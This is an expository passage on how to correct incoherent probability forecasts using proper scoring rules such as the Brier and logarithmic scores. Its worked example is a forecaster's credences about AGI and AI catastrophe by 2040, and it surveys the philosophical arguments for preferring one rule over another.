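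*Coherent conditional probabilities and proper scoring rules* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2011) uses a stricter definition of coherence, which ignores the outcomes in which every bet would be called off. Under this definition, the 90% and 70% are incoherent. This agrees with the scores, because replacing them with 60% and 40% lowers the Brier penalty by 0.18 if AGI arrives, with or without a catastrophe, and changes nothing if it doesn't. Schervish and his co-authors had conjectured that a stricter definition could still make coherence match freedom from domination, and Gilio and Sanfilippo prove that theirs does for every bounded, continuous, strictly proper rule. Their theorem covers the Brier score but not the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no upper limit. *Coherent conditional previsions and proper scoring rules* (Biazzo, Gilio and Sanfilippo) extends the result from probabilities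 to expected values, such as the expected number of deaths given AGI, when the quantity has finitely many possible values.

Gilio and Sanfilippo fill in the missing truth values with the forecaster's own credence. In the outcomes without AGI, our forecaster's conditional claim would have a "truth value" of 0.25. Every outcome is then a point with three coordinates, and we can project her forecast onto the set of weighted averages of these points, which is convex. The projection scores better than her forecast in every outcome, which is all their theorem requires, but it isn't always coherent. Under the Brier score, the projected credences are 49.1%, 21.4% and 8.6%, and the first two imply at least 10.5% for catastrophe. The gap has shrunk from 7.5 points to 1.9, but she would have to correct the forecast again.

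### Methods for correcting conditional forecasts

The logarithmic correction in this section already has a literature of its own. Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari (2009), in *On the use of a new discrepancy measure to correct incoherent assessments*, measure the discrepancy between stated credences and a distribution as

sum over claims of (probability of the condition) × (binary KL divergence for the conditional credence).

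An unconditional claim has a condition that is certain to hold, so its weight is 1. Hess and Levine credit the same three researchers with proposing binary KL divergence for correcting incoherent credences. Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari study the measure's formal properties in *Correction of incoherent conditional probability assessments* (2010).

According to Capotorti and colleagues, the discrepancy is convex and always has a minimum. If the minimizing distribution gives every condition a positive probability, the corrected forecast is unique. If it gives some condition a probability of zero, the minimization does not determine the credences conditional on it. The procedure then repeats on those credences alone until it has determined them all. The score is undefined for credences of exactly 0 or 1, so Capotorti and colleagues keep these fixed unless doing so creates an obvious contradiction.

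The method can also be adapted to forecasters who give ranges. In one example, the probability of an event is between 10% and 30% given A, between 20% and 40% given B, and between 60% and 80% given that at least one of A and B occurs. No choice of numbers within these ranges is coherent, because the first two ranges limit the third probability to about 52%. The procedure fixes one end of one range at a time, finds the coherent forecast closest to what the other ranges allow, and takes the lowest and highest values for each probability across all six runs. The corrected ranges are 12% to 41%, 26% to 54%, and 49% to 65%.

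Other methods don't start from a scoring rule. Capotorti and Regoli (2008), in *Coherent correction of inconsistent conditional probability assessments*, look for a solution that is close to the stated credences but adds as little new information as possible. Baioletti and Capotorti, in *A further step for efficient corrections of inconsistent probabilistic data sets*, minimize the sum of the absolute changes in order to handle large problems. Each conditional claim can be true, false or called off, so 20 claims could have up to 3²⁰ outcomes, or about 3.5 billion. According to the 2023 version of the paper, their method avoids the exponential growth in memory use of methods that list outcomes.

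However, minimizing absolute changes does not guarantee a better score. For our forecaster, the smallest total change is to raise the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 12.5% and leave the other two numbers unchanged. If AGI then arrives without a catastrophe, this correction increases her Brier penalty from 0.315 to 0.328.

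## Testing how far the correction depends on the scoring rule

For the three-claim forecast, the Brier correction puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 8.3%, and the logarithmic correction (from binary KL divergence) puts it at 6.0%. Each correction lowers the penalty in every outcome under the rule that produced it. But a forecaster may not know which rule someone will use to grade her, so she also needs to know how each correction scores under the other rule.

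### Scoring each correction by the other rule

The table compares the stated forecast with the Brier correction under the logarithmic score, and with the logarithmic correction under the Brier score.

| Outcome by 2040 | Log penalty, stated | Log penalty, Brier correction | Brier penalty, stated | Brier penalty, log correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI and a catastrophe | 4.120 | 3.730 | 1.275 | 1.338 |
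| AGI but no catastrophe | 1.794 | 1.808 | 0.675 | 0.670 |
| A catastrophe but no AGI | 4.120 | 3.597 | 1.275 | 1.245 |
| Neither | 1.175 | 1.199 | 0.375 | 0.364 |

The Brier correction has a higher logarithmic penalty than the stated forecast in the two outcomes without a catastrophe. If AGI arrives safely, for example, the changes to the two AGI credences together lower the penalty by 0.022, but raising the credence in catastrophe from 5% to 8.3% adds 0.036. Someone who believed the Brier correction would be 92% confident that no catastrophe will happen, and so that the correction will have a slightly higher penalty than the stated forecast. They would still expect the correction to have a lower penalty on average, because its penalty is 0.389 lower if AGI arrives and a catastrophe follows.

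The logarithmic correction does worse under the Brier score in only one outcome, AGI with a catastrophe. It raises the credence in catastrophe by just 1 point, which lowers the score by 0.018, while the changes to the other two credences raise the score by 0.081.

### No forecast is safe under both rules

No coherent forecast dominates the original three-claim forecast under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, because dominating it under the Brier score requires a higher probability of catastrophe than dominating it under the logarithmic score allows. By contrast, in the example in which E implies F, a credence of 0.725 in both claims dominated the original under three different rules.

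Take the Brier score first. Suppose a coherent forecast lowers AGI by α, raises catastrophe by γ and raises AGI without catastrophe by ν, where any of these can be negative. Write *S* for α² + γ² + ν². Expanding the squares gives the reduction in Brier penalty in two of the outcomes:

- AGI and a catastrophe: 1.9γ − α − 0.7ν − *S*
- neither: α − 0.1γ − 0.7ν − *S*

If the new forecast dominates, both reductions are positive, and so is any weighted average of them. Giving the first a weight of 85% and the second 15% leads to

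1.6γ − 0.7(α + ν) − *S* > 0.

The three changes have to close the 10-point gap, so α + ν is at least 0.1 − γ. Substituting this gives

2.3γ > 0.07 + *S*.

Three numbers that add up to at least 0.1 have squares that add up to at least 0.01/3, so *S* is at least 0.0033. Therefore γ is greater than 0.0319, and every coherent forecast that dominates the original under the Brier score assigns catastrophe a probability above about 8.2%.

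For the logarithmic score, it is easier to work with products. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the product of the credences given to what happened, so a lower penalty means a larger product. Writing *a*, *c* and *n* for the new credences in AGI, catastrophe and AGI without catastrophe, a dominating forecast must satisfy:

- AGI but no catastrophe: *an*(1 − *c*) > 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.95 = 0.16625
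- neither: (1 − *a*)(1 − *n*)(1 − *c*) > 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.95 = 0.30875

Taking square roots and adding the two lines gives

√(1 − *c*) × [√(*an*) + √((1 − *a*)(1 − *n*))] > 0.9634.

A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so the expression in square brackets is at most (*a* + *n*)/2 + (2 − *a* − *n*)/2, which equals 1. Therefore √(1 − *c*) is greater than 0.9634, and *c* is below about 7.2%. If the forecaster also assigns zero probability to a catastrophe without AGI, as both corrections do, the limit falls to about 6.8%.

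The two sets of dominating forecasts therefore don't overlap. A forecaster who compromises by putting catastrophe at 7.7% isn't guaranteed to score better than the original credences under either rule.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, describes a simpler case with the same feature. Phil has a credence of 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation, and no coherent forecast dominates his under both the logarithmic and the spherical score. Under the logarithmic score, a dominating coherent forecast must put the claim between 84.9% and 85.9%. Under the spherical score, it must be between 83.9% and 84.8%. The Brier score allows 84.2% to 85.1%, which overlaps with both ranges, so some coherent forecasts dominate Phil's under the Brier score and one of the others, but none does under all three.

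A forecaster who faces both the Brier and the logarithmic score could add the two penalties. The total is an additive, strictly proper rule whose correction is 45.5% for AGI, 6.3% for catastrophe and 39.3% for AGI without catastrophe. This correction is sure to lower the total penalty, but it might not lower both the Brier and the logarithmic penalty. It also depends on the scales of the two scores, since doubling every Brier penalty before adding would move it towards the Brier correction.

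### What every additive rule agrees on

When a forecast breaks a single linear condition, as the three-claim forecast does, the direction in which each credence should move is the same under every additive strictly proper rule. This is because the nearest forecast satisfies φ′(*y*) − φ′(*x*) = λ*k*, where *k* is the claim's coefficient in *c* + *n* − *a* = 0. Since the slope φ′ always increases, a credence rises when λ*k* is positive and falls when it is negative. λ is the same for every claim, so the credences in the two claims with a coefficient of 1 move together, and the credence in AGI, which has a coefficient of −1, moves the opposite way. *c* + *n* − *a* must rise from −0.1 to 0, so the credence in AGI must fall and the other two must rise.

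The sizes of the three changes also have to add up to 10 points, and none of them can be negative. So whatever the rule, the corrected credences lie in these ranges:

- AGI: 40% to 50%
- AI catastrophe: 5% to 15%
- AGI and no AI catastrophe: 35% to 45%

We can use this to reject some proposed corrections without choosing a rule. One of the shortcuts considered earlier sets the negative probability to zero and rescales the others, which lowers the probability of AGI without catastrophe from 35% to 31.8%. No additive strictly proper rule gives that answer.

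The rules need to agree only on the direction in which each credence moves and on the total movement. Suppose we wanted a correction of 49% for AGI, 12% for catastrophe and 37% for AGI without catastrophe. We could choose a curve whose slope rises by the same amount between 0.05 and 0.12, between 0.35 and 0.37, and between 0.49 and 0.50. These intervals don't overlap, so the slope can rise gently across the first and steeply across the last. This rule is contrived, but it is continuous and strictly proper, and it produces the correction we wanted. The same construction works for any split of the 10 points in which all three credences change.

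### Weighting the claims

A forecaster can get the same freedom with the ordinary Brier score by weighting the claims differently. The dominance guarantee still holds, because Predd and colleagues' result allows a different scoring rule for each claim. *Dominating countably many forecasts* makes the related point that the sum of finitely many strictly proper scores, one per forecast, is also strictly proper.

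Under a weighted Brier score, each claim's share of the gap is inversely proportional to its weight. If catastrophe has weight *w* and the other claims have weight 1, the correction raises the probability of catastrophe by 10/(1 + 2*w*) percentage points.

| Weight on catastrophe | AGI | AI catastrophe | AGI and no AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.2% | 13.3% | 35.8% |
| 0.5 | 47.5% | 10.0% | 37.5% |
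| 1 | 46.7% | 8.3% | 38.3% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 7.0% | 39.0% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 5.5% | 39.8% |

Weights affect the logarithmic correction in the same way, but less strongly. Halving the weight on catastrophe raises its corrected probability from 6.0% to 6.9%, and doubling the weight lowers it to 5.5%.

We can produce any split of the gap by setting each claim's weight to one divided by the share we want it to take. For example, a Brier score with weights of 1 for AGI, 4.8 for catastrophe and 1.07 for AGI without catastrophe reproduces the logarithmic correction almost exactly. Someone who saw only the corrected credences could not tell whether a different rule or different weights produced them.

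A forecaster who cares most about accuracy on catastrophe changes that credence least, because a high weight also increases the penalty for raising the credence if no catastrophe happens. The nearest coherent forecast therefore makes more of the correction in the other credences. The guarantee then applies only to the weighted penalty. With a weight of 10 on catastrophe, the corrected forecast has a higher ordinary Brier penalty than the stated forecast if AGI arrives and a catastrophe follows (1.351 compared with 1.275).

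Weights can also represent how much evidence supports each credence. Hess and Levine consider experts who each watch some number of independent trials and report how often an event occurred. The coherent probabilities that make those reports most likely minimize a weighted sum of divergences, with each expert's number of trials as the weight. But the method measures binary KL divergence from the stated credences to the coherent ones, which is the reverse of the direction used in the dominance proof, so the result may not score better than the stated credences in every outcome. It also requires counts of trials, which nobody has for AI catastrophes.

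### Changing the list of claims

The correction also depends on which claims the forecaster lists, even if the scoring rule and the weights stay the same. Suppose she adds a 95% credence that there will be no AI catastrophe by 2040. This follows from her 5% credence in catastrophe, so it adds no information about her opinion. But the rule now penalizes a change in the probability of catastrophe twice, once for the claim and once for its negation, which has the same effect as doubling the claim's weight. Under the Brier score, the corrected probability of catastrophe falls from 8.3% to 7.0%, and under the logarithmic score it falls from 6.0% to 5.5%.

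She could instead add "AGI and AI catastrophe by 2040: 15%", the difference between her 50% and her 35%. This has the opposite effect:

| List of claims | Catastrophe, Brier correction | Catastrophe, logarithmic correction |
|---|---|---|
| The original three | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| With "no AI catastrophe: 95%" | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| With "AGI and AI catastrophe: 15%" | 11.0% | 9.3% |

Under either rule, choosing one addition over the other changes the correction by about 4 points, more than the 2.3 points between the rules on the original list. Each added claim gives extra influence to the credences she derived it from. The 95% reinforces her low credence in catastrophe, while the 15% reinforces the two AGI credences that conflict with that low credence. If she had noticed that AGI with a catastrophe can't be more likely than catastrophe, and had given the combination 5% instead of 15%, the Brier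 correction would again have been 7.0%.

Hess and Levine call a method *content invariant* if restating the same information doesn't affect its answer. In their example, a meteorologist puts rain at 40% and clouds at 70%. We can infer that she puts sun at 30%, so it shouldn't matter whether she says so. They propose scoring every claim whose probability we can infer from an expert's statements, or a smaller set from which we can build the rest, and then averaging over those claims so that experts who say more don't get extra influence.

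Even with the same divergence, the choice of method can change the result substantially. In one numerical example, two experts each give coherent credences, but their combined credences conflict. Applying binary KL divergence to the stated credences alone gives one claim a merged probability of 25%, while three content-invariant methods using the same divergence give 42% to 46%.

However, Hess and Levine define content invariance for experts who are each coherent. An incoherent forecaster's statements can support conflicting inferences, as with the two values for AGI with a catastrophe, so there may be no agreed content for a correction to preserve.

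Even with coherent people, some methods of merging views depend on the list. Pettigrew imagines two flu experts who give these coherent credences about the date of the next pandemic:

| | 2019 | 2020 | Neither year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmen | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Donal | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Minimizing the average squared distance to the two experts gives 2019 a probability of 40%, whether or not the list also includes the claim "2019 or 2020". Minimizing the average generalized KL divergence gives 39.8% without that claim and 39.0% with it. With squared distance, adding such a claim doesn't change the result when every expert is coherent, but it can when one person's credences conflict, as the AGI example shows.

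### Where the agreement on direction fails

We assumed an additive rule in the argument about directions. We can construct a rule that isn't additive by scoring the four outcome probabilities that the forecaster's credences imply. We found earlier that these are 35%, 15%, −10% and 60%. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and the truth values of the four outcomes. We use squared error because the logarithmic score is undefined for a probability of −10%. Like the Brier score, this rule rewards honesty, but each of its terms can depend on several credences, so it doesn't split into one penalty per claim.

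To correct the forecast under this rule, we raise the −10% to zero and take 3⅓ points from each of the other outcomes. The corrected credences are:

- AGI: 43.3%
- AI catastrophe: 11.7%
- AGI and no AI catastrophe: 31.7%

The last of these has fallen from 35%, although every additive rule would raise it. Under the rule that produced it, the correction still lowers the forecaster's penalty by at least 0.0133 in every outcome. Pruss's dominance theorem for non-additive rules therefore doesn't determine whether a particular credence must rise or fall.

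Two additive rules can also move a credence in opposite directions when a forecast breaks several coherence conditions at once. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 10% by 2030, 4% by 2035 and 1% by 2040. These probabilities should never fall as the date moves later. Correcting the first drop alone would raise the 2035 credence, while correcting the second alone would lower it. The nearest coherent forecast makes all three credences equal, at a value that depends on the rule. Under the Brier score, that value is their average, 5%, so the 2035 credence rises. The logarithmic score instead uses the geometric mean of their odds, which corresponds to a probability of about 3.5% and lowers the 2035 credence.

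In the equations, each broken condition has its own multiplier, and a credence that appears in two conditions moves according to the sum of two terms. If the terms have opposite signs, the direction of the move depends on their sizes, which differ between rules. The directions are the same for all additive rules only if each credence's terms all have the same sign.

The correction also depends on whether the rule is strictly proper. If a rule is proper but not strictly proper, announcing your true credences minimizes the expected penalty, but announcing something else may do equally well. Predd and colleagues point out that several coherent forecasts can then tie for nearest, and that the guarantee weakens to a penalty that is no higher in any outcome. In the extreme case of a rule that always gives a penalty of zero, every coherent forecast is equally near.

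### Reporting a correction

A corrected forecast is easier to interpret if readers can see which parts of it depend on the method. The following steps are enough for a short list of unconditional claims:

1. **Report the original credences.** List them with the possible outcomes, the condition they break and the size of the gap.
2. **Report what doesn't depend on the rule.** If the forecast breaks one linear condition, give the direction in which each credence must move and the range in which it must end up. If it breaks several, check whether they push any credence in opposite directions.
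3. **Choose a main rule and test another.** If someone will grade the forecast, use their rule as the main one. Give both corrections, score each by the other rule, and name the outcomes in which it does worse than the original.
4. **Vary the weights.** Double and halve the weight on each claim in turn, and report how far the credence of most interest moves. If the main correction uses unequal weights, explain why.
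5. **Vary the list.** Add the negation of an important claim, then add a claim whose probability follows from the stated credences. If different credences imply different values for it, try each value.

A report on the AI catastrophe credence in the three-claim forecast might then read:

The stated credences are incoherent by 10 percentage points. Under any additive strictly proper rule, the correction raises AI catastrophe from 5% to between 5% and 15%. The Brier rule gives 8.3%, and the logarithmic rule gives 6.0%. Doubling the weight on catastrophe lowers the Brier figure to 7.0%, and halving the weight raises it to 10.0%. Adding claims implied by the stated credences puts the Brier figure between 7.0% and 11.0%. No coherent forecast is sure to improve on the original under both the Brier and logarithmic rules.

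## Arguments for choosing one scoring rule over another

The Brier correction puts the AGI forecaster's probability of catastrophe at 8.3%, and the logarithmic correction puts it at 6.0%. No coherent forecast is sure to improve her score under both rules. If one of the rules were the right measure of accuracy, she could ignore the other. People who argue for a particular rule usually propose a property that any measure of accuracy should have, and then show that few rules have it.

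### What accuracy alone requires

At a minimum, a scoring rule's penalty should fall when a credence moves towards the truth. The Brier score meets this requirement, but so does the same formula with any other positive exponent in place of 2. John Norton objects in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* that the accuracy argument for coherence depends on the exponent being exactly 2, since the proof fails if it is changed to 2.01 or 1.99.

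Changing the exponent in the squared-error penalty even slightly can make incoherent credences dominate coherent ones. Suppose exactly one of three claims is true, and a forecaster gives each the same credence, *x*. With an exponent of *z*, her penalty is (1 − *x*)ᶻ + 2*x*ᶻ, whichever claim is true. When *z* is 2, the penalty is lowest at *x* = 1/3, which is the coherent choice. The lowest point moves to about 33.49% when *z* is 2.01 and to about 33.18% when *z* is 1.99. Three credences of 33.49% add up to more than 1, yet they dominate three credences of 1/3 when *z* is 2.01.

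Norton concludes that the general idea of accuracy contributes little to the argument, and that restricting attention to strictly proper rules tacitly assumes the laws of probability. Defenders of these rules look for a justification that doesn't mention probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes one by Robert Williams and Richard Pettigrew. They propose that if someone must give the same credence to every claim on a list, the most accurate choice should be the proportion of the claims that are true. If one claim in three is true, that choice should be 1/3. Exponents of 2.01 and 1.99 both fail this test because they make a slightly different credence the most accurate. Williams and Pettigrew prove that the continuous, additive measures that pass are exactly the strictly proper ones.

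Norton expects every such reply to fail, because any premise strong enough to establish coherence must already presuppose it. A forecaster who has decided to be coherent doesn't need to settle that dispute. But she can't use the test to choose between the Brier and logarithmic scores, because both pass it.

In 1998 Joyce imposed a condition called convexity, which requires that if two forecasts are equally inaccurate, the forecast halfway between them is more accurate than either. Maher replied that Joyce's reasoning supports only a weaker condition, which requires the halfway forecast to be at least as accurate as the other two. Absolute error, the measure Maher defends, meets this weaker condition.

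Joyce later offered a different defense of convexity. Someone is about to draw a ball from an urn with nine white balls and one black one, and gives "black" a credence of 0.1. A pill would raise or lower that credence by 0.01 at random. If the ball is black, taking the pill increases the average Brier penalty by 0.0001 and the average logarithmic penalty by 0.005, but reduces the average spherical penalty by 0.0001. Joyce suggests that random changes of opinion shouldn't improve accuracy on average. An opponent can answer that, under any strictly proper rule, the person already expects the pill to make their credence less accurate. Joyce leaves convexity as an optional condition, and accepting it would rule out the spherical score but not the Brier or logarithmic score.

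### Symmetry and the Brier score

The best-known argument for the Brier score is that the distance from one forecast to another should equal the distance back. Pettigrew combines this symmetry requirement with an earlier argument that accuracy should be measured by an additive Bregman divergence, because only these divergences reflect both closeness to the truth and agreement with frequencies. Squared distance is the only symmetric additive Bregman divergence.

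We can prove this in two steps. Setting *d*(*y*, *x*) equal to *d*(*x*, *y*) and collecting terms gives

[φ(*y*) − φ(*x*)]/(*y* − *x*) = [φ′(*x*) + φ′(*y*)]/2.

The left side is the average slope of the curve between *x* and *y*, and the right side is the average of the slopes at the two ends. The two sides are equal for every pair of points only if the slope changes at a constant rate. The curve is then quadratic, so its divergence is a multiple of squared distance.

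The economist Reinhard Selten argued that the distance should be symmetric. He imagined that two theories assign different probabilities and that one theory is right. The penalty for believing the wrong theory should measure its distance from the right one. If that penalty depends on which of the two is wrong, he argued, the rule favors some theories over others merely because of the probabilities they assign.

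Suppose one theory gives an event a 1% chance in each trial, and the other gives it a 0.01% chance. Under binary KL, believing 0.01% when 1% is right adds about 0.036 to the expected penalty, while the reverse mistake adds 0.0095. Under the Brier score, both mistakes add the same amount.

A defender of the logarithmic score can reply that the difference reflects how strongly evidence would count against each mistake. If the true chance is 1%, one event in 100 trials is a typical result, and it favors 1% over 0.01% by 37 to 1. If the true chance is 0.01%, the typical result is no events, which favors 0.01% over 1% by only 2.7 to 1. Symmetry is therefore a substantive premise, and someone who cares about evidence has reason to reject it.

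D'Agostino and Sinigaglia (2010) argue for the Brier score from different premises. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they assume that the penalty for each claim depends on the difference between the credence and the truth value, and they use the same formula to measure the distance between any two forecasts. Their second condition concerns two forecasters who rank a pair of claims in the same order. Swapping one forecaster's credences in those claims increases the distance between their forecasts. Roughly, the condition requires this increase to depend only on the gap between each forecaster's two credences. Squared distance meets the condition because the increase is twice the product of the two forecasters' gaps.

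One question raised in the encyclopedia is why differences should matter instead of ratios. But the logarithmic score also passes the first condition, because its penalty is −ln(1 − difference), where the difference is between forecast and truth. It fails the second only if we use the same formula for the distance between two forecasts, but the distance the logarithmic score generates is binary KL divergence. The argument therefore also needs the premise that one formula must measure both distance from the truth and distance between forecasts.

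The statistician Leonard Savage made a similar assumption in one of his two derivations of the Brier score, which Joyce presents. If the same formula must also grade estimates of probabilities, and only the size of each error may matter, then any additive, convex, strictly proper rule is a weighted sum of squared errors. This result doesn't determine the weights. Joyce makes them equal by also assuming that only credences and truth values should affect the penalty, but accepts that some evaluations may give more weight to informative claims. The choice of weights can change the corrected probability of catastrophe more than the choice between rules does.

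Leitgeb and Pettigrew's 2010 characterization assumes that inaccuracy increases with Euclidean distance from the truth. According to the encyclopedia, this assumption has no independent support, because using the sum of absolute differences in place of Euclidean distance would lead to absolute error instead. Joyce defends circular contours with an analogy from archery. On a target that adds vertical and horizontal errors, an arrow 9 inches low and 2 inches right beats one 6 inches low and 6 inches right, even though the second is closer to the center. Archery has no preferred directions, so a circular target seems fairer. But each axis in a forecast is a separate claim, so it is less obvious that direction should be irrelevant there.

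Joyce also praises the Brier score because it splits into two meaningful parts. Suppose someone gives ten claims a credence of 0.8 and seven turn out true. The average squared error is 0.22. Of this, 0.01 is the squared difference between 0.8 and the frequency of 0.7, and 0.21 measures how far the group mixes true and false claims. The logarithmic score's average penalty of 0.639 splits in the same way, with 0.028 for the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 and 0.611 for the mixture. For every strictly proper rule, the average penalty for a credence of *x* when a proportion *f* of the claims are true is *H*(*f*) + *d*(*f*, *x*), where *H*(*f*) is the penalty an honest forecaster with credence *f* expects and *d*(*f*, *x*) is the extra penalty for reporting *x* instead. The split is therefore no reason to prefer the Brier score.

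### Extreme errors

Another point in the Brier score's favor, according to Pettigrew, is that it is more forgiving of extreme inaccuracy than the logarithmic score.

Suppose 100 claims all turn out true. One forecaster gives 99 of them a credence of 0.9 and the last a credence of one in a million. Her rival gives every claim 0.8. The Brier score penalizes her less than her rival (about 2.0 against 4.0), but the logarithmic score penalizes her more (24.2 against 22.3), even though she was more accurate on 99 of the 100 claims. Had she given the last claim a credence of 0, her total logarithmic penalty would be infinite, however accurate she was on the others.

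Infinite penalties also complicate the theory. The logarithmic projection may fail to dominate a forecast that includes a 0 or a 1. Joyce acknowledges that his 2009 theorem doesn't cover rules whose penalties become infinite.

Someone who favors the logarithmic score can answer that wrongly assigning a probability of 0 deserves a severe penalty because conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, can never raise that probability. A forecaster who wrongly rules out a catastrophe therefore cannot learn from warning signs. This answer is less convincing when a forecaster writes 0% only because she is rounding 0.4%. More importantly, it supports a severe penalty near 0 but not the exact logarithmic formula. For example, adding a small multiple of the logarithmic score to the Brier score would also make the penalty for false certainty infinite.

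### Updating on evidence

Conditionalization gives probability 0 to every outcome that the evidence excludes, and multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1. We could instead treat learning as a kind of correction, and move to the nearest probabilities that fit the evidence. Pettigrew calls this the principle of minimal mutilation, because it changes the old credences as little as possible.

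A coherent forecaster gives 2% to AGI with a catastrophe, 38% to AGI without one, 1% to a catastrophe without AGI, and 59% to neither. She then learns only that AGI will arrive by 2040. The table shows her new probabilities if she scores each of the four outcomes as a separate claim.

| Method | AGI and a catastrophe | AGI but no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 2% | 38% |
| Conditionalization | 5% | 95% |
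| Nearest by squared distance | 32% | 68% |
| Nearest by binary KL | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| Nearest by generalized KL | 5% | 95% |

Squared distance divides the missing 60 points equally between the two remaining outcomes. Her probability of catastrophe given AGI rises from 5% to 32%, although she has learned nothing about how dangerous AGI is. Even if she had assigned probability 0 to AGI with a catastrophe, squared distance would raise it to 30%. Generalized KL avoids this because it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, as conditionalization does.

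This is the main argument for generalized KL. As the table shows, it doesn't extend to binary KL, the divergence that produces the logarithmic correction of 6.0%. Anyone arguing for "the logarithmic rule" therefore needs to specify whether it scores a list as a whole or each claim separately.

A similar problem arises with uncertain evidence. Suppose the forecaster merely raises her probability of AGI from 40% to 70%. Jeffrey conditionalization leaves her probabilities of catastrophe given AGI and given no AGI unchanged, so her overall probability of catastrophe rises from 3% to 4%. Generalized KL gives the same answer, while squared distance raises it to 17%.

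In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) found that Jeffrey's rule violates their requirement to minimize inaccuracy unless we assume from the start that the relevant conditional probabilities stay fixed. They proposed an alternative updating rule. An earlier abstract of the paper describes the result as showing that Jeffrey's rule is illegitimate. In *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, Levinstein argues instead that the alternative is an irrational way to update, and that we should therefore reject the Brier score and all other quadratic scoring rules.

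The best defense of the Brier score is that a forecaster should choose her updating plan before the evidence arrives. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out a theorem by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace that, under every strictly proper measure of inaccuracy, a person who judges plans by her present credences will expect the plan to conditionalize to be the most accurate. Suppose our forecaster considers in advance what credence in catastrophe to adopt if she learns that AGI will arrive. By her present credences, 5% has an expected squared error of 0.0475 in that case, and 32% has one of 0.1204, so 5% is the better choice by the Brier score itself. *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, 2024) includes this argument among the significant results available to those who use the Brier score.

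The defense works for conditionalization but does not solve the problem with Jeffrey's rule. It also suggests that learning and correcting are different tasks. A forecaster who updates starts with coherent credences that she can use to judge a plan. The three-claim forecaster has no coherent credences and has received no new evidence. She could repair her forecast with squared distance and then learn by conditionalization. An opponent of that combination would have to show that she must use the same divergence for both tasks.

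### Scoring only the credence in what happened

Another argument for the logarithmic score is that, when exactly one claim on a list is true, the penalty for the whole list depends only on the credence given to that claim. Suppose AGI will arrive in one of three periods. One forecaster gives them credences of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another gives 50%, 25% and 25%. If AGI arrives in the first period, both forecasters receive a logarithmic penalty of 0.693. Their Brier penalties are 0.5 and 0.375, so the second forecaster does better only because of how she divided her credence between the two periods in which AGI didn't arrive.

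Statisticians call a scoring rule local if the penalty depends only on the credence in the outcome that happened. For three or more outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only smooth, strictly proper local rule, apart from changes of scale and added constants. To see why, let *f*(*p*) be the penalty for giving probability *p* to the outcome that happens. A forecaster whose real probabilities are *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃, … announces the probabilities *p* that minimize the sum of *q* × *f*(*p*) over all the outcomes, subject to the announced probabilities adding up to 1. Announcing her real probabilities can be best only if *q* × *f*′(*q*) is the same for every outcome. Since this must hold for every set of probabilities, *f*′(*q*) must equal a constant divided by *q*, which makes *f* a logarithm.

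A supporter of the Brier score can object to locality on the grounds that the first forecaster was more confidently wrong about the second period, and that a measure of accuracy should include her credences in false claims. The argument for locality is also of limited use for correcting incoherent credences. Binary KL comes from scoring each claim separately, which gives the forecasters different penalties, 1.386 and 1.269. Generalized KL avoids the difference only when the credences add up to 1, and incoherent credences often don't.

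Pettigrew points to Imre Csiszár's derivations of squared distance and generalized KL from different sets of axioms, which let us choose between them by their formal properties. When exactly one claim on a list is true, squared distance preserves the differences between the credences, as long as none would become negative, while generalized KL preserves their ratios. A forecaster who is surest that one date is twice as likely as another has a reason to preserve ratios, while one who is surest that it is 10 percentage points more likely has a reason to preserve differences. Many forecasters won't have a firm view about either.

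Generalized KL has a particular difficulty with overlapping claims. In the flu example, adding the claim "2019 or 2020" changed the experts' combined forecast under generalized KL but not under squared distance, and Pettigrew counts this against generalized KL. He adds that geometric averaging, the way of combining forecasts that goes with generalized KL, isn't clearly defined when claims overlap, because it isn't clear how to rescale the credences. A defender of generalized KL can answer that squared distance loses this advantage when the experts are incoherent, since adding an implied claim to the AGI forecast changed the Brier correction too.

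### Averaging forecasters

Arguments about how to combine several people's forecasts can also bear on how to correct one person's. Pettigrew considers groups in which people disagree with each other and are individually incoherent. We could correct each person's credences and then average the results, or average first and then correct.

Amira, one of his imagined flu experts, has a credence of 50% in a claim and 10% in its negation. Benito, another of the experts, has credences of 20% and 60%. Suppose we give Amira a weight of 0.4 and Benito 0.6. Arithmetic averaging adds their weighted credences. Geometric averaging multiplies their credences, each raised to the power of the person's weight, and then rescales the results to add to 1. Another method averages the log-odds. The table shows the final probability of the claim.

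| Averaging method | Correction | Correct, then average | Average, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Squared distance | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Arithmetic | Generalized KL | 48.3% | 44.4% |
| Geometric | Squared distance | 45.8% | 49.6% |
| Geometric | Generalized KL | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| Log-odds | Binary KL | 47.5% | 47.5% |

Pettigrew also considers combining and correcting the experts' credences in one step, by finding the coherent forecast with the smallest weighted average divergence to them. He proves that squared distance is the only additive Bregman divergence for which this method always matches arithmetic averaging followed by correction. Generalized KL is the only one for which all three methods agree when the averaging is geometric. Both results hold up to a change of scale and apply to lists of claims of which exactly one is true.

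These results don't show that either pair is better. Pettigrew compares them to booster rockets, which add force to an argument that someone already has. A good reason to use arithmetic averages becomes a reason to correct with squared distance, and a good reason to use geometric averages becomes a reason to correct with generalized KL. Likewise, a good reason to use either divergence becomes a reason to use the matching average. Agreement between averaging and correcting can't single out a rule, because every additive Bregman divergence has a matching way of averaging, as another of Pettigrew's theorems shows. It averages the slopes φ′ instead of the credences, which for binary KL means averaging log-odds.

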